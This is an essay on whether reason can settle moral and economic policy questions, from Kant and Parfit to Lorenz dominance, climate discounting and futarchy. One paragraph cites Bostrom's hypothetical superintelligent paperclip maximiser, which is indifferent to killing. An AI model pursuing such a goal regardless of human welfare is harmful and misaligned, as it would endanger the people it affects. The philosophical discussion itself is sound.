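Gewirth worked in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1785 that the moral law is inseparable from the idea of a rational will. One of Kant's tests is whether you could will that everyone act on the same principle as you. A man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it fails this test. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not get a loan by making one.

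The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gave a modern version of this argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and they often answer by thinking of themselves in a role, such as parent or citizen. Korsgaard argues that these roles can give people reasons only if they also value their own humanity, meaning their nature as creatures who need reasons to act. She then argues that anyone who values her own humanity must value everyone's. An egoist will answer that she values her own humanity because it is hers. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so no reason can have force for only one person. But a person can understand someone else's reasons without adopting them, as a negotiator can with the other side's.

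Henry Sidgwick, the English utilitarian, looked for moral principles that were self-evident, as the axioms of mathematics seem to be. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he rejected most of the candidates as vague or empty and kept a few, which come to roughly this:

- What is right for one person is right for anyone else in relevantly similar circumstances.
- A person should care about their later good as much as their present good, except where the later good is less certain.
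- From the point of view of the universe, one person's good is no more important than the equal good of another.

Sidgwick hoped that the last of these would move an egoist to benevolence. If she says that her happiness is good for the universe, he can point out that other people's happiness must be equally good. But if she says only that she ought to pursue her own happiness, she has made no claim about the universe. Sidgwick thought the difference between one person and another was real and fundamental, and he could not prove that it should not affect a person's ultimate aim.

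In the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics*, which ended with the word "failure", Henry Sidgwick concluded that reason seemed to support both egoism and benevolence. The two would always recommend the same actions only if something, such as a just God, ensured that doing right benefited the person who did it.

### Whether an aim can be irrational

Hume denied that anyone could choose their aims by reason alone. He wrote that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not going against reason. In his view, we can call a preference unreasonable only if it depends on a false belief or on a poor choice of means.

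Hume also argued that moral judgements move people to act, whereas beliefs about facts never do so without a desire. If so, moral judgements are not beliefs, and reason cannot discover that they are true. Philosophers have objected to each premise of this argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral epistemology. Some, for example, think that believing an act is wrong can motivate a person by itself.

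The British philosopher Derek Parfit invented a character in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to show, against Hume, that aims can be irrational. The man cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that the days of the week are only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this man was plainly irrational, although he has no false beliefs and his preferences are consistent.

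The American philosopher Sharon Street defended the man, suggesting that if his indifference lasted through Tuesday, he might bear the pain calmly, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, and hardly suffer. He would then be odd but not obviously irrational. Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), replies that this man has a sensible reason to schedule his pain for Tuesdays, since it bothers him less then.

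Chappell therefore offers the man a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday that he will mistake for a Wednesday, and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit thought.

Chappell's version makes the example much clearer, but it still relies on an intuition that Street can resist. Street thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on their "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points", in a passage quoted by Walden. On her view, someone who is consistently indifferent to pain on Tuesdays has no reason to avoid it, and someone who is consistently indifferent to the suffering of others has no reason to relieve it. She accepts that the same is true of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants above all to torture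 people, so the rest of us can oppose him but cannot show that he has made a mistake. Most people find this hard to believe, which is some evidence against it, but nobody has identified an error in Caligula's reasoning that he would have to recognise.

Even if Parfit is right, his example shows only that arbitrary aims are irrational. A minister who cared about every citizen except those born on a Tuesday would be irrational in much the same way. The aims of those who support B, C and D are not arbitrary like this, because people can intelligibly care about how poor the poorest are, how much the country produces and who earned the money.

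Philosophers have had the same argument about superintelligent machines. Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012 that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to make paperclips. Some moral realists reply that a mind clever enough to master mathematics would also see that suffering is bad and that paperclips are not worth pursuing. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a paperclip maximiser makes no error, and its indifference to killing is no evidence about whether killing is wrong. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that two machines with different goals do not even disagree, because "should" has no shared meaning between them. Chappell replied there that morality consists of standards "common to all fully reasonable agents".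 Bostrom and Chappell could both be right if being fully reasonable takes more than intelligence.

### Evolution and moral truth

Street's best-known argument, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), is against moral realism, the view that some things are right or good independently of anyone's attitudes. The argument starts from the influence of natural selection on human values. Creatures that saw a danger to their lives as a reason to seek it out, or that attacked their own young, left few descendants. People in almost every culture think they should protect their children and return favours, and chimpanzees have similar tendencies.

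Street asks how this influence is related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, people could have arrived at the truth only by an extraordinary coincidence. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The realist can say instead that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street considers this poor science because a simpler explanation is available. Parents who valued their children's survival had more surviving children, whether or not their values were correct.

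Street argues that careful reflection will not solve the problem, because people can assess one value only by relying on others, and all of them have the same doubtful origin. She concludes that what is right depends on the attitudes of those who value things, not that nothing is right or wrong.

Realists have answered in several ways. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the view that evolved attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (Harvard University, 2011) reports a common response that Street's argument proves too much. Evolution also shaped people's sense of what is a good reason to believe something, yet hardly anyone thinks that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes.

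In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) explains why sceptics treat factual beliefs differently from beliefs about values. An animal that wants to avoid predators will do better if it has true beliefs about where they are. Its values influence which goals it has, and natural selection favours goals that lead to more offspring, whether or not they are good.

Huemer is a realist himself, and he proposes discounting the moral intuitions most likely to be products of bias. Most people feel they owe far more to their own family and country than to strangers. Natural selection would have produced that feeling even if it were mistaken, so we should trust it less than intuitions that have no such explanation. This is good advice if some intuitions are free of the problem, but Street denies that any are.

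Huemer's method might weaken the case of the partisan who puts her own country first, but it would do less to settle the choice between B, C and D. Street argues that the advantages of cooperation explain both people's admiration for altruism and their sense that those who help others deserve help in return. Supporters of redistribution can appeal to the first, and people who think that workers deserve what others agreed to pay them can appeal to the second.

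An imagined reasoner need not have evolved, so Street's account of human history does not apply to it directly. But if people can assess values only by using other values, the same is presumably true of any reasoner. A reasoner that began with no values would have no way to assess any. If its designer gave it some values, we could ask why anyone should think those were the true ones.

### Whether moral theories are converging

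Parfit hoped that moral disagreement would eventually fade. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival theories lead to the same principles. Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit compared these philosophers to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. Their agreement mattered to him because if people still had deeply conflicting moral beliefs under ideal conditions, it would be hard to maintain that they could recognise moral truths. The philosopher Susan Wolf replied that the three traditions may each capture something different that matters, and need not lead to the same principles.

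The latest PhilPapers survey shows that professional philosophers are far from agreement. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that the survey took place in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 23 percent completed it. The figures in the table come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* and give the share of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer or none.

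| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are there objective moral truths? | Moral realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
| Which general moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| What do reasons for action depend on? | Aristotelian view 39%, Humean 31%, Kantian 19% |
| Which political philosophy is right? | Egalitarianism 44%, communitarianism 27%, libertarianism 13% |

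Deontologists put duties and rights first, consequentialists judge by results, and virtue ethicists start from good character. Humeans roughly tie reasons for action to a person's desires, Kantians to rational agency, and Aristotelians to a good human life.

Most of these philosophers, then, believe there are moral truths, but no theory of what those truths are has majority support. A realist also does not have to think that reason could find them without moral premises. The Kantian view of reasons, which is closest to Gewirth's and Korsgaard's, has the least support of the three.

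This disagreement doesn't prove that reason can't settle moral questions. Philosophers may differ because of religious beliefs, views about the economy or bias, and an unbiased reasoner would have none of those problems. But the disagreement does count against the idea that the answer is obvious to anyone who thinks clearly. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. In the same survey, 70 percent of those who answered a question about rational disagreement said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19 percent said that they cannot.

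### How much policy would follow

Suppose that the rationalists are right and reason can discover moral truths. The reasoner might then argue for policy D like this:

1. Everyone's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their income, and equally so for everyone.
2. The government ought to choose the policy that produces the most satisfaction in total.
3. Therefore, the government ought to choose D.

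If reason had proved the second line, nobody would have to assume it, but the line would still be a moral premise and the argument would be invalid without it. A proof about triangles likewise needs the axioms of geometry, however obvious they are. Anyone who doubted the proof of the second line could accept every income figure and reject D.

With a principle as specific as that one, the facts would be enough to identify a policy. The principles that rationalists claim to have established are usually much more general. Gewirth thought that his principle required protection from violence, a democratic government and support for people who cannot secure their own freedom and well-being. It required people to give that support when they could do so without a comparable loss to themselves. He also ranked goods by how necessary they are for action, so food and health for the poorest group come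 before extra income for the richest.

This could settle the choice if the poorest were badly enough off. Suppose that nobody can stay healthy and housed on less than £17,000 a year. Of the four policies, only B gives the poorest that much, so Gewirth's principle would favour B. But if £11,000 is enough, B, C and D all meet everyone's basic needs. The choice between B and D would then affect only extra income, which is additive well-being for everyone. Under B, each of the poorest has £2,000 more than under D, and everyone else has £4,000 less. An equal right to well-being does not determine how to weigh these amounts against each other.

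People who accept much the same argument have also disagreed about what it requires. Gewirth's former student Roger Pilon used a version of it to defend a limited state that protects people from force and fraud but gives nobody a right to welfare. He would presumably oppose both B and D.

Kant's followers have divided in a similar way. Rawls presented his theory, which gives priority to the least advantaged, as an interpretation of Kant. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick appealed to Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means, and concluded that taxing earnings to help others is on a par with forced labour. Kant's test of universal law does not settle the disagreement. A person could consistently will that every government maximise total income, or that every government put the poorest first.

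Sidgwick took his axiom of benevolence to mean that people should aim at the greatest total good, which he identified with pleasure. A reasoner who accepted this and knew how much pleasure each policy would produce could choose between them. But in the PhilPapers survey, 13 percent of those who answered the question about well-being leaned towards the view that it consists of pleasure or other experiences. A majority preferred a list of several goods, and anyone who uses such a list has to decide how much each item counts.

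Parfit's principles are the ones that would make things go best, so applying them to B, C and D requires an account of what makes one outcome better than another. Parfit took seriously the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. On that view, B can be better than D even if D produces more total satisfaction.

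## Verdicts that survive disagreement about morality

People who start from different moral principles sometimes support the same law. If every serious moral view favoured the same policy, the reasoner could recommend it without knowing which view was correct.

The American economist Bryan Caplan argues in *Do Normative Economists Need Explicit Moral Premises?*, a post on Econlib, that economic advice needs a moral premise, but that in many cases almost any premise will do. He was replying to a Swedish economist who had accused him of quietly assuming utilitarianism, because economics alone has no implications for policy. Suppose that legalising the sale of human organs would make sick people healthy and poor people rich. Caplan thinks that only malevolence or blind love of the status quo would then count against it. Likewise, nobody asks a doctor who recommends washing your hands to state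 a moral premise. Someone could believe that hand-washing is infinitely evil, but Caplan sees no point in discussing a view that is "both ridiculous and rare".

Caplan is right about the doctor. Recommending soap does require the premise that disease is bad, but stating it would waste the patient's time. The organ example is much less convincing. Many people would accept Caplan's prediction and still object, because they think the body should not be for sale or that buyers would be exploiting the poor. Almost every country bans organ sales. Caplan grants that popular moral premises occasionally conflict, but seems to underestimate how often.

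His argument also depends on how many people hold a moral view, but we can't tell from that number whether the view is correct. For much of history, few people thought that slavery should be abolished. The philosopher Dan Brock makes a similar point about government ethics commissions in *Public Moral Discourse* (1995). A majority can reasonably decide whether to pay for a park, but it would be odd for a commission to announce that it had found, by six votes to five, that patients have a moral right to refuse life-sustaining treatment. Brock thinks that only the quality of the arguments can settle such a question.

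### What dominance can rule out

We can make Caplan's idea precise by listing the moral premises under which a verdict has to hold. One policy dominates another, relative to that list, if it is at least as good under every premise and better under at least one. Whether one policy dominates another therefore depends on which premises are listed.

The Pareto test uses a very large family of moral views, including every view on which a change is good if someone gains and nobody loses. When gains and losses are measured by income, the test settles only one of the six pairs of policies, ranking C above A.

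Economists can rank more pairs of policies by adding premises, which makes the family smaller. A common method is to line people up from poorest to richest and keep a running total of their incomes. The graph of these totals, divided by the size of the population, is called a generalised Lorenz curve. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization teaches the method to policy analysts in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*. One policy dominates another if its running total is never lower and is higher at some point. The table gives the totals for one person from each group, in thousands of pounds.

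| Policy | Poorest | Poorest and middle | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 150 |
| B | 18 | 58 | 144 |
| C | 12 | 54 | 155 |
| D | 16 | 60 | 150 |

C dominates A because it is ahead at every point. D also dominates A, since it is ahead at the first two points and level at the third. In each of the other four pairs, each policy is ahead at some point. For example, B is ahead of C among the poorest, but C has the higher total for all three. The method therefore rules out A but does not rank B, C and D.

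The economist Anthony Atkinson explained in 1970 why these curves matter morally. He considered every measure of social welfare that adds up the value of people's incomes and treats an extra pound as worth something to everyone, but less to a richer person. If two policies have the same total income, all these measures rank the first at least as high as the second exactly when the first's running total is never lower. As Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) point out, this was surprising because economists had mainly regarded Lorenz curves as descriptions of inequality. Partha Dasgupta, Amartya Sen and David Starrett showed in 1973 that the result doesn't require welfare to be a sum, and Anthony Shorrocks extended it in 1983 to policies with different totals.

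We can see without calculus why the theorem holds for A and D. If we start with the incomes under A, move £6,000 from each of the richest people to someone in the poorest group, and then move another £4,000 from each of the richest to someone in the middle group, we get D. Anyone who thinks that such transfers never make a society worse must therefore rank D at least as high as A.

The family behind these theorems shares four premises:

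- A policy's value depends only on the incomes it produces.
- Extra income for one person is an improvement if nobody else's income changes.
- It makes no difference which person has which income.
- Moving income from a richer person to a poorer one does no harm, provided that the richer person does not end up the poorer of the two.

People who accept all four can still disagree about the open pairs. For example, A is better than B if inequality aversion (η) is 0, but B is better if η is 0.5. More information about incomes would not settle the disagreement, because Shorrocks's theorem guarantees that for each open pair, some measures in the family rank one option higher and some rank the other higher.

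Between countries, the method settles most comparisons. Moore, in *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure*, reports that John Bishop, John Formby and Paul Thistle used it to rank about 82 to 84 percent of the pairs in two international data sets. Comparing people at the same position in each country's income ranking, without the premise about transfers, still settled 75 to 78 percent. (Statisticians also have to check that a difference between two curves is not due to chance in the samples, and Beach and Davidson (2025) illustrate tests for this with Canadian census data.)

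These figures probably overstate how useful the method would be to a government. Average incomes differ enormously between rich and poor countries, so one curve often lies far above another. The options a finance minister compares are usually much closer together. Even if the method could rank most pairs of options, it might not identify the best one, as the four policies show.

### Objections to the shared premises

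The economist Melvin Reder pointed out that, because of envy, we cannot be sure that people are better off when everyone has more of everything. They may also care about what others have. Each of the richest has £90,000 more than each of the poorest under A, and £89,000 more under C. A rich person who cared mostly about that gap might prefer A, although C would pay them more. To declare C better for everybody, an evaluator must either assume that nobody feels this way or decide that such feelings should not count.

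More people would dispute the premise about transfers. Someone who believes that the richest own what they earned could accept that C is better than A but not that D is. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard illustrates the objection in his essay *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* with two changes that each benefit 99 percent of people and harm 1 percent. One enslaves the 1 percent, and the other ends a government subsidy to them. Even if the gains and losses in satisfaction were about the same, so that an evaluator who looked only at the numbers could not tell the changes apart, most people would judge them very differently.

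Respect for unanimous preferences can also conflict with personal liberty, as Amartya Sen proved in 1970. In his example, two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but would prefer that Prude had to.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
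|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose what people read is their own business. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude's wishes should decide, so it is better that nobody reads it. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd's wishes should decide, so it is better that Lewd reads it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle it is better that Prude reads it. Each of the three outcomes is therefore worse than one of the others.

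Someone who puts liberty first will let Lewd read the book, although both men would prefer that Prude read it. Another common answer is that the two could make a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not. That would satisfy both of them, but somebody would have to make sure that Prude read it. Sen's example shows that following unanimous preferences is a moral premise that a reasonable person may sometimes reject. It does not undermine the verdict that C is better than A, as long as people care only about their own incomes.

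### When people agree because their beliefs conflict

Everyone may prefer the same option only because some of them are wrong about the facts. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either could back down. Each gives a value of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which would be fatal. If each is 85 percent sure that he will win, the duel has an expected value for him of

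0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

Both therefore prefer to fight, and by the Pareto principle society should prefer it too. But they cannot both have an 85 percent chance of winning. One will win and the other will die, so their combined value is 1 − 5 = −4 whoever is the better shot.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, though they do not argue that the duel should not take place. They propose following unanimous preferences only when everyone gives the same probabilities to the options' outcomes. They prove that under this rule, society's values must be a weighted sum of individuals' values, and its probabilities a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities. Earlier theorists had shown that following unanimous preferences in every choice, as the Pareto principle requires, generally makes such a combination impossible unless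 one person dictates the result.

A later proposal, *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), allows people's actual beliefs to differ but also requires that some single set of beliefs would make everyone prefer the change. The duel fails this test because each gentleman would need a chance of winning above five in six, and no single set of beliefs can give both of them that. An exchange of tea for coffee between people with different tastes passes. The paper treats the two cases differently because tastes cannot be wrong, whereas at least one of two incompatible beliefs must be.

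Even shared probabilities can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses a problem called complementary ignorance, in which people agree about a probability only because each has a different piece of the evidence. Suppose the economy is in one of four equally likely states, and a reform would work only in states 2 and 3. Anna knows that the economy is in state 1 or 2, and Ben knows that it is in state 1 or 3. Each gives the reform a 50 percent chance. If they pooled their evidence, they would know that the economy is in state 1 and the reform will fail. Exchanging estimates would not reveal this, because with this kind of evidence each would say 50 percent whichever state the economy was in.

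Researchers are still studying which agreements a society should respect. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), for example, examines a rule that applies when people have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes, even if their beliefs differ. An unbiased reasoner who knew every fact would not need any of these rules to expose a false belief. In the duel, the reasoner would know which gentleman was going to die, and that he would never have agreed to fight if he had known.

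### Agreement for different reasons

Philippe Mongin goes further in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), arguing that when people prefer the same thing for different reasons, their agreement has no moral force of its own. All the residents of a town may want a new bridge without considering how it will redirect trade. Someone deciding whether to build it should therefore look at the residents' reasons as well as their preferences. Mongin also applies the argument to choices whose outcomes are known, so it would cover people who agree about the facts of a policy but support it for different moral reasons.

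Cass Sunstein takes a much more favourable view of such agreements, which he called "incompletely theorized" in 1995. People may agree that the law should protect endangered species, for instance, although some think we have duties to nature, some want to keep ecosystems stable and others hope rare plants will yield medicines. Sunstein argued that judges and citizens can often settle a particular case this way without settling a deeper dispute, and that they show respect for one another by not attacking each other's basic commitments unnecessarily. He accepted that an agreement can be stable and still be unjust.

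The difference between the two examples helps us decide when to trust an agreement. The gentlemen's beliefs about the duel cannot both be true, so at least one of them has no good reason to fight. The reasons for protecting species could all be true together, and learning that one was false would not undermine the others. When people agree on the facts but start from different moral views, nobody's support has to depend on a factual mistake. Their agreement is a good reason for a government to act, especially if it believes it should govern in ways citizens can accept. But it doesn't show that the policy is right, because all of their moral views could be mistaken.

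Climate policy is an unusually well-measured case. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and colleagues surveyed philosophers who had written about discounting, using the same questions they had earlier put to economists. The figures in the table come from a working-paper version, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. As before, δ is the pure rate of time preference and η is inequality aversion.

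| | Philosophers | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Number who responded | 29 of 46 | 197 of 627 |
| Mean recommended discount rate | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Median recommended discount rate | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Median δ | 0% | 0.5% |
| Median η | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Mean weight on ethics rather than market returns | 78.5% | 61.5% |

The University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action* reports that 77 percent of the economists and 91 percent of the philosophers found a discount rate of 2 percent acceptable. When Nesje and colleagues put each group's median values into a climate model, both sets led to warming of about 1.4°C by the end of the century and a 2020 carbon price of slightly more than $200 a tonne.

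The philosophers gave very different reasons for their answers. One thought that future people's welfare should not count for less when we are wrongfully harming them. Another thought it acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to those "nearer and dearer to us". The economists more often suggested technical improvements to the standard method, while the philosophers tended to question whether adding up welfare was the right approach.

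The evidence for this agreement is thin. Only 15 of the philosophers answered any of the numerical questions. The 91 percent who accepted a rate of 2 percent were all but one of those who answered the relevant question, so only about eleven philosophers answered it. Those who objected to putting a number on what we owe to future people may have been the most likely to leave it blank. One respondent replied that political deliberation should set the rate.

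The agreement also depends on a forecast of income growth. For the climate model, the median philosopher's values were a δ of 0.075 percent and an η of 1.25, and the median economist's were 0.5 percent and 1. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, Ramsey's formula gives discount rates of 2.6 and 2.5 percent, because the philosopher's greater concern for future people (lower δ) and greater dislike of inequality (higher η) nearly cancel out. A loss of £1,000,000 in a century is then worth £79,000 today to the philosopher and £85,000 to the economist. If incomes stop growing, η no longer matters, and the same loss is worth £928,000 to the philosopher and £607,000 to the economist. So people with different moral premises may agree about climate policy only while they expect future generations to be richer.

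### Leaving the moral choice to others

An adviser who cannot find a policy that every view supports can still show which policy each view supports. The simplest way is to repeat the calculation under several moral assumptions, as EPA did when it reported the cost of carbon at more than one discount rate. The next table does this for the risky version of policy B, which might drive investment abroad. Each entry is the policy with the highest expected welfare.

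| Chance that B works | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | C | D | B |
| 75% | C | D | D |

The table shows that better forecasts would matter only to people with a strong dislike of inequality. If η is 2, B is best when its chance of working is above about 91 percent. Otherwise D is best, and people whose η is 1 will also choose D. No forecast of B's chances would change the choice of someone whose η is 0.

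The adviser still has to decide which settings and policies to include. If D were missing from the list, someone with an η of 1 would choose B. Rothbard thought that even an adviser who takes someone else's aims as given cannot stay neutral. He argued that an economist who believes a central bank is harmful might do best to give it bad advice, so one who helps it meet its aims must approve of them. That seems right about an adviser who works for one side, but it applies much less to one who publishes a table that all sides can use.

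The climate economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch propose a more ambitious version in *Cartography of pathways* (2015). They compare researchers to mapmakers and politicians to navigators. Researchers would work with the public to identify several routes, such as limiting global warming to 1.5°C, 2°C or 3.5°C, and determine what each would involve. After a public debate, politicians would choose a route, and researchers would study what happened.

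Edenhofer and Kowarsch follow the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that people learn what they want partly by finding out what it takes to get it. They do not think researchers can first establish value-free facts and leave the values to everyone else. For example, a government might aim to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, and then discover that this means growing so many crops for fuel that food prices rise. It would have to add food security to its aims and might reconsider the 2°C limit.

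They hope such maps will reveal policies that opposing camps can both support, even if their "more fundamental value conflicts remain unresolved". They also expect many conflicts to remain, and accept that weighing one aim against another requires a social welfare function and fair democratic procedures. This division of labour is sensible, and probably a better guide to real policy-making than a table of results for different values of η. But a person who learns that fuel crops raise food prices will revise an aim only if they already care about people going hungry.

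Robin Hanson, the economist who argued for common priors, proposes a much sharper separation of values from beliefs in *Futarchy*, where citizens would vote on values and bet on beliefs. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which could include income, health, leisure and inequality. For each proposed policy, traders would bet on how high the measure would be with the policy and without it. Bets on whichever case did not happen would be refunded. The policy would become law if the market estimate of national welfare was clearly higher with it than without it. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), Hanson argues that democracies are often bad at gathering information, while speculative markets are very good at it.

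Critics doubt that the market prices would measure what a policy causes. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines markets on two coins. Coin A has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Coin B lands the same way every time, and there is a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. The organisers will toss whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 if it lands heads, and cancel the bets on the other coin.

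Coin A is the better one to toss because it is more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for a bet on B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, they will push its price up, B will be tossed and the bet will pay $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall, B won't be tossed and everyone will get their money back. A risky policy could look better than a safe one for the same reason. When Bolton Bailey tried a version of the coin bet with real traders, they priced B well above A, although they knew that A was more likely to land heads.

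In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that such prices mislead only when new information can arrive between the trading and the government's decision. He suggests announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. In Bailey's experiment, the prices were accurate by the time the market closed, because the organisers had revealed a day earlier what kind of coin B was. Hanson's remedy would work for the coins, but governments may find it hard to ensure that no relevant information arrives late. Traders might also have reasons to push for a bad decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that, in some markets of this kind, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing the worse option to win.

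Even if the prices were perfect, somebody would have to choose the measure of welfare. Hanson calls his system ideologically neutral because it could lead to extreme socialism or a minimal state, depending on what voters want. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) examines the use of such markets in online organisations whose members vote on how to run them. Traders there might be asked whether a policy would raise turnover above a certain figure by a certain date. A few people could choose the values built into that question, even if the members approved it in a routine vote. Accurate traders would favour C if the measure were total income, but B if it were the income of the poorest group.
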